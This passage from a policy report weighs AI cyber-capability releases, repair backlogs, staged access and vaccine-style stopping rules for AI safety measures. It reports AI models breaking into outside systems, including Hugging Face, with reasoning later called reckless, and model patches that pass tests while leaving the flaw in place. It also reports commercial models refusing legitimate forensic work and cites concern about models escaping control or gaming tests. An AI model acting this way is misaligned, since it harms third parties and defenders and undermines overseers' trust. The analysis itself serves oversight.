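Neither count covers the whole project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part, and that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may repair their own products without those repairs appearing in Anthropic's figures. This helps reconcile the backlog with Mosk's finding that the Glasswing firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Large companies have staff to do the work, and Mosk could measure repair times only for flaws already fixed or disclosed.

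The danger is also smaller than the backlog suggests, because some reports are wrong, repeated or minor. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without such a review. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that way.

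AI could also help repair software, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two advanced models to patch six serious flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the software behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place, which is dangerous because the maintainer may then stop looking for it.

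A long list of unpatched flaws is itself a hazard, since anyone who stole it would have thousands of ready targets. Anthropic withholds the details of each flaw until its disclosure period ends. Attackers with a similar model may find the same flaws on their own, and this becomes more likely the longer repairs take.

### Whom does a delay affect?

Commey's model estimates how much a release adds to what each group could get anyway. If a group acquires substitutes at a yearly rate *λ*, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). If the released model is worth *q* to the group, the release therefore adds

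*q* × e^(−*λt*)

to its expected capability at that time. Commey's baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. Opportunistic attackers are people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would make little effort to find a substitute. Their rate is close to zero.

| Time after release | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders | Added for opportunistic attackers |
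|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79*q* | 0.84*q* | nearly *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | nearly *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | nearly *q* |

Release therefore helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Suppose that a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated attackers' hands. After one year, release then does more good than harm only if a unit in opportunistic attackers' hands causes less than 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 times as much harm. If opportunistic attackers still gain one unit, this threshold falls to about 0.05 under Commey's assumption that the model is slightly more useful to attackers (*q* = 1.10) than to defenders (*q* = 0.95).

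The result can also reverse. If defenders find substitutes quickly (a rate of 1.5 per year) and sophisticated attackers find them slowly (0.2 per year), release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders after a year.

These rates are illustrative. Commey cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If an equivalent open-weight model appears after six months, all three groups could get it at once, and withholding the original would make little difference after that. Commey's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that each group finds substitutes independently. Its figures for opportunistic attackers a year or more after release are therefore probably too high. However, some advanced open-weight models still need expensive hardware.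 Kimi K3's developer, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips, which few opportunistic attackers or small defenders have.

Commey then compares four release policies, adding the benefits of wide access, the value of having many defenders, the burden of safeguards on legitimate users and the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Each policy ranks best in some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

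| Policy | When it tends to win | Share of combinations won |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | Misuse is moderate, and attackers would soon find a substitute | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | Misuse is a larger problem, but defenders gain a lot from eventual wide access | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | Misuse is severe, and attackers are slow to find a substitute | 18.3% |
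| Open weights with few restrictions | Misuse is so rare that safeguards mostly hinder legitimate users | 6.8% |

Safeguards on open weights can be worth having even though skilled attackers can remove them, because they still stop some opportunistic attackers. Controlled access is better when misuse is severe, because delaying release keeps the model from people who have no other way to get it.

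The shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose for 13 inputs and are not probabilities. Controlled access is the best option in 7.7% of the combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. In the baseline case, giving defenders a 1.72-year head start is slightly better than an immediate open release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows.

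### A game between attackers and defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more confident conclusion with a different model, a game in which the developer decides how long defenders have a new AI system before attackers get it. An attacker then races to exploit flaws before a defender repairs them. Each side attempts one step a week, and its AI system determines the chance of success.

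The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for all customers to install it. A step with a weekly success rate of 0.25 takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps at the rates Landolt and colleagues use for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview gives the following average times for a single flaw.

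| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the new model to both sides speeds up the attacker more than the defender, and only exclusive access puts the defender ahead. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers have, and gain little when both sides improve together.

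They tested this for four successive upgrades, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, with 150 random draws of the success rates for each. Early release to defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, and the share was highest for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. For that upgrade, the best head start in a game with two flaws was 24 weeks, which reduced attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week. With one flaw, the best head start was 12 weeks. Both estimates call for caution because adding one flaw doubled the best head start, and real defenders may have thousands of flaws to repair.

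The success rates are the weakest part of the model because nobody measured them. Landolt and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 benchmark results and other evidence, then asked it to estimate the rates as each of five security experts. The random draws reflect how much these five disagreed. As with the simulated experts in the models of AI-assisted cybercrime, GPT-5.1 could make the same mistake in all five roles, and it would not show up as disagreement.

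The draws also vary each rate independently, so they rarely include cases where all the attacker's rates are wrong in the same direction. If Schneier is right that older models find flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, an attacker with Opus 4.6 would be faster than the table assumes. Raising only Opus 4.6's rate of finding flaws to match Mythos Preview's would cut the attacker's average time from 11.7 weeks to 10.4, almost the same as the defender's.

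The game's rules favour a head start too. Attackers can't steal the new model or find a substitute while defenders have it to themselves, so the only downside of waiting is a fixed weekly penalty, for which Landolt and colleagues had no data. At Commey's baseline rate, sophisticated attackers would have about a 35% chance of obtaining a substitute within 24 weeks. The game also has a single defender, who always gets the new model first, so it leaves out everyone a real staged release excludes.

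The range of 80% to 95% shows that the result holds under moderate changes in the estimated rates, provided the game's rules are roughly right. It is therefore not the probability that a staged release is the right policy. The more useful finding is that the defender's speed in writing and testing patches had the largest effect on the outcome, which fits the evidence from the repair backlog.

### The cases for wide release and for restriction

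One argument for wide release is that some defenders can't get a substitute for a withheld model. A state that wants an advanced hacking model may be able to steal or build one, but a small hospital can't. If the state already has an equivalent, withholding the model from both leaves only the hospital worse off.

Because they know their own systems, many defenders may also find and repair problems that a few large companies would miss. They may also need a model that no provider can switch off. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers, which also kept the evidence private. Commey notes that one case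 doesn't show how often such refusals happen or how much the open model helped.

A developer's commercial interests can lead it to restrict a model for too long, because it earns money from controlled access whether or not defenders use the time to fix anything. To win customers, it may also release the weights too early, even though misuse would harm other people.

The main reason to restrict access is that a free and convenient model may make the most difference to opportunistic attackers. The repair backlog strengthens this case, because if maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, giving more people a tool for finding flaws will mostly lengthen the queue, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. A developer can also widen restricted access later but cannot withdraw published weights.

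Supporters of wide release can argue that a queue of nearly four years is no reason to wait, because attackers will probably have equivalent models long before the queue is cleared. This is a strong objection to a very long head start, but not to a short one for companies that can ship repairs within weeks. For volunteer projects, paying people to check reports and write patches would probably reduce risk more than extending the head start by a few months.

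Developers can also help other defenders while restricting a model. Commey suggests that hospitals and other critical organisations could keep a vetted model on their own computers for emergencies, or that providers could relax their safeguards for identified responders. Either option would have helped in a case like Hugging Face's without giving everyone the model. But each also creates another target for thieves, since a stolen copy or account would have fewer safeguards than the public version.

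## Setting a decision rule and revising it as evidence arrives

Once an analyst has estimated a measure's net risk, decision-makers have more options than yes and no. The right one depends on how certain it is whether the measure raises or lowers net risk, and on whether the direction is the same for everyone.

| Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|
| Net risk is below zero for every group at any reasonable weight | Adopt |
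| Net risk is below zero only if a precaution works | Adopt on condition that the precaution is in place |
| Some groups benefit and others don't | Restrict to the groups that benefit |
| The sign is unclear and a study could settle it | Postpone |
| Net risk is above zero, or new evidence has pushed it there | Reject or stop |

Postponing a measure lets the target risk continue. If the measure would prevent ten break-ins a month, each month of study means ten more break-ins. It makes sense to demand less evidence for a measure that is easy to undo, such as a monitor, than for publishing a model's weights.

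Medical researchers and regulators decide repeatedly whether to proceed with a treatment. Before a trial starts, researchers set stopping boundaries, the results that would lead them to end it early. During the trial, an independent data monitoring board checks the accumulating results against those boundaries. After approval, regulators monitor for harms too rare for the trial to detect. The history of the rotavirus vaccine shows what each of these safeguards can do.

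### The withdrawal of RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The United States licensed the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, in August 1998. In trials the vaccine had prevented 70–90% of severe cases, but a few vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block the bowel. The trials were too small to show whether the vaccine was responsible. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016), the package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect, and the national reporting system added a search term for it.

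Less than a year after the vaccine's introduction, the system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, and the US suspended vaccination. A national study then found that the odds of the condition were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. The absolute risk was about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, with estimates ranging from one in 5,000 to one in 12,000, according to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*.

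*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) calls the withdrawal of the rotavirus vaccine prudent for the US, where the virus killed 20 to 60 children a year, compared with about 500,000 in Africa and Asia. But the American decision ended the vaccine's use everywhere, partly because some developing countries were reluctant to test a product that the US had dropped. Bhan and Green argue that this may have led to millions of deaths.

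The result changes little after accounting for the main counterargument, which is that intussusception is also more dangerous in poor countries. It kills up to 25% of patients there, according to *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age*. Bhan and Green cite an estimate that a vaccine with 50% efficacy would prevent about 44,000 deaths a year in India. Giving RotaShield to 25 million infants a year there would cause about 2,500 cases of intussusception and up to 625 deaths. Net risk would be 625 − 44,000, or about −43,400 deaths a year.

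Bhan and Green also say it isn't obvious how dangerous a vaccine would have to be for its harms to outweigh its benefits. On deaths alone, the Indian figures give a break-even point of about one case per 140 infants. Few people would accept a risk that high if they could develop a safer vaccine instead.

But "millions of lives" is probably too high. With 500,000 deaths a year and 50% efficacy, a vaccine that reached every child from the first day would have saved 2.5 million lives over a decade. But by July 2011, five years after the US licensed the next rotavirus vaccine, no low-income country had adopted one. If RotaShield had reached 10% of children, it would have saved about 250,000 lives, so going without it was still a very large loss compared with a rare side effect.

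Even in the US, RotaShield would prevent more deaths than it caused. Vaccinating the roughly 4 million children born there each year would cause about 400 cases of intussusception and, at the death rate implied by later American data (0.3%), about one death. Yen and colleagues estimate that rotavirus vaccination prevents 14 deaths among each year's births there. The case for withdrawal in the US therefore has to rest on something other than the number of deaths, such as the prospect of a safer vaccine or the damage to parents' trust in other vaccines.

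### How the next vaccine passed

RotaTeq, the next vaccine, was already in mid-stage trials. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes its main safety trial, in which about 70,000 infants received either the vaccine or a placebo. Most of the paper's authors worked for the manufacturer, Merck.

If the vaccine were harmless, each case of intussusception would be equally likely to be in either group. The monitoring board could recommend stopping the trial if the vaccine group's share of the cases was so large that chance would produce a share at least that large less than 2.5% of the time. Six cases out of six would cross this boundary, because ½⁶ ≈ 1.6%, but five out of five would not (3.1%). Later on, 9 out of 10 or 12 out of 15 would cross it. A second boundary covered the week after each dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous.

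Checking repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. In Merck's simulations, the trial of a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of being wrongly stopped, and the trial of a vaccine like RotaShield had an 85–91% chance of being stopped. The trial also had to show at the end that the vaccine was unlikely to multiply the risk by more than ten. This requirement was stricter than it sounds, because the researchers expected only about eight cases, and with eight cases the vaccine would pass only if no more than four occurred in the vaccinated group.

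RotaTeq passed its trial, but the trial could not rule out a smaller risk of intussusception. If the vaccine caused five extra cases per 100,000 infants, the 35,000 infants vaccinated in the trial would have had fewer than two extra cases. Even *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants*, which pooled trials with 200,594 infants, found no significant increase.

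Surveillance did find one, partly by comparing the week after vaccination with other weeks in the same infants' lives. In some countries, RotaTeq and a rival vaccine, Rotarix, caused about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants. Yen and colleagues compare this harm with the benefit for one year's births, followed to age five:

| Country | Rotavirus deaths prevented | Intussusception deaths caused | Rotavirus admissions prevented | Intussusception admissions caused |
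|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 663 | 2 | 11,551 | 41 |
| Brazil | 640 | 3 | 69,572 | 55 |
| United States | 14 | 0.1–0.5 | 53,444 | 35–166 |

Health authorities kept both vaccines. In 2012 advisers to the World Health Organization dropped the age limits on the first and last doses, to reach children who came to clinics late. The WHO also advised countries not to delay vaccination just because they lacked a surveillance system. By May 2016, 81 countries had introduced the vaccines.

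### A stopping boundary for an AI measure

The same method works for common AI harms. In the backup example, the company predicted that its rule would prevent 80 data losses a year and raise leaks from two to eight, with each leak five times as bad as a loss. The rule breaks even at 80 ÷ 5 = 16 extra leaks, or 18 in total. The company could pause the rule when the number of leaks would be implausibly high if its prediction were correct, using the same 2.5% limit as the vaccine trial.

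| Time since the start | Leaks predicted | Pause at | Chance of reaching this if the rule only breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 6 | 30% |
| 6 months | 4 | 9 | 54% |
| 12 months | 8 | 15 | 79% |

If the prediction is right, the chance of a false alarm across all three reviews is at most about 5.5%. But the first review would usually fail to flag a rule that does no good, so three months without an alarm is weak evidence of safety. The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent. If one stolen password opens ten backups, the count crosses the boundary at once, though such a theft is a good reason to pause anyway.

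Pausing a safety measure brings back the target risk. Without backups, the company would lose data nearly seven more times a month, so it should decide in advance what will replace them. A short protocol could cover this and the other decisions:

1. **Write down the prediction first.** Record the alternative, the groups affected, the expected rate of each harm, the weights and who chose them, and the results that would change the decision. Give the reviewer a dated copy so that nobody can adjust it later.
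2. **Log exposure as well as events.** For hacking tests, this means the number of runs that could reach real systems. For a monitor, it includes a sample of the actions it did not flag, and for a staged release, attacks on defenders without access. Keep the activity logs, the model version and a list of the tools each agent had. Look for harm on a schedule instead of waiting for complaints. Staff in the RotaTeq trial contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and completed safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants.
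3. **Fix the triggers for a pause.** Use a numerical boundary for common harms and a single event for severe ones, such as a model entering an outsider's system. A new model version or a large rise in use should trigger a review, because the old rates may no longer apply. State what evidence would justify a restart.
4. **Choose reviewers who do not run the measure.** They need the raw logs, the power to order a pause and the right to publish their conclusions.

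Anthropic's response to its break-ins included parts of this approach. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and kept some closed until a person had reviewed them. It also found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A second person should therefore have to approve any decision to ignore a trigger.

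### Outside review in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed in September to investigate the four break-ins. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR appears to have published no findings by early December.

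The prospect of outside review had already helped. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some transcripts, and this led it to the fourth incident. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after further analysis of its own, it concluded in September that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless.

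This kind of inquiry starts after the harm, whereas a monitoring board watches from the beginning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and would require running the models involved, reading transcripts and interviewing staff.

METR's other work for Anthropic shows how much the terms of a review matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.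 METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

People can also disagree about whether a threshold set in advance has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Doctors can usually agree on whether an infant has a blocked bowel, but a threshold for AI is much less useful if the developer alone decides whether a model has crossed it.

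Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that this is not enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The revocable authority seems the most serious problem, because a larger or more detached evaluator would have it too. A vaccine trial's board can also only recommend stopping, but a regulator can then refuse to license the vaccine.

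The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside review to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first committee review by then.

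The accord is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that it sets no date for the auditors to finish. The auditors may also arrive a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. No deadline requires a company to say what result would make it stop a test or withdraw a model, which a monitoring board would need to know first.

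### Objections to deciding by net risk

A developer that estimates the harm from its own safety measure has an incentive to find little. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* points out that the company involved has the fastest access to the evidence, but also strong commercial and reputational reasons to settle on an explanation quickly. Defenders of net accounting can reply that Merck wrote the criteria for its own vaccine trial, and that boundaries set in advance, a monitoring board and regulators limited its ability to skew them. A developer that decides by instinct has the same incentive and leaves less for outsiders to check. This reply is good where outsiders can see the inputs, but much weaker where the developer can redact them.

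Consent is harder to deal with. Parents chose to enter their infants in the RotaTeq trial, but the companies that AI models broke into never agreed to take part in a test. Skipping the tests would also expose people to risks they never accepted, which is a reason to count outsiders' losses alongside the benefits. But it does not give the developer the right to decide how much those losses matter.

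Who sets the weights should depend on who is exposed to the harm. A company and its business customers can negotiate how many false alarms a monitor may raise. For harm to outsiders, the weights should come from a body that answers to them, such as a regulator or legislature. The RotaShield vaccine shows what can go wrong otherwise. American officials weighed the risks for American infants, but their decision also affected children in countries with far more to gain from the vaccine. Until such a body exists for AI, a developer can publish the break-even weight for others to judge, cap the harm to any one outside group, and notify and compensate the people it harms. Compensation makes the lack of consent less serious but is not a substitute for consent.

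Another objection is that developers can use a good total to excuse avoidable harm. In the earlier made-up example of hacking tests, a developer might settle for the live test because its net risk was −0.8, even though the sealed simulation's was lower, at −2.1. Comparing a measure with its safer versions, as well as with doing nothing, answers this objection. Bhan and Green describe a similar principle in public health ethics, called necessity, under which a harm is permissible only if no other way of reaching the goal would conflict less with other moral considerations. They add that a slightly riskier vaccine may still be justified if it is cheap enough to reach many more children. A developer could make the same argument for a cheaper test, but should have to show that the money saved would prevent more harm elsewhere.

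Finally, precise figures can hide guesses. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the tests. A net risk of −2.1 looks equally scientific whether its inputs were measured from logs or guessed in a meeting. Supporters can reply that going ahead without a number also involves a guess, and that writing it down lets others challenge it. For that to work, the developer has to label each input as measured, borrowed from a similar case or guessed, and give a range. Where even a range would be arbitrary, as it may be for loss of control, the developer should write "no estimate" and rely on a checkable condition, such as whether people can still shut the system down.
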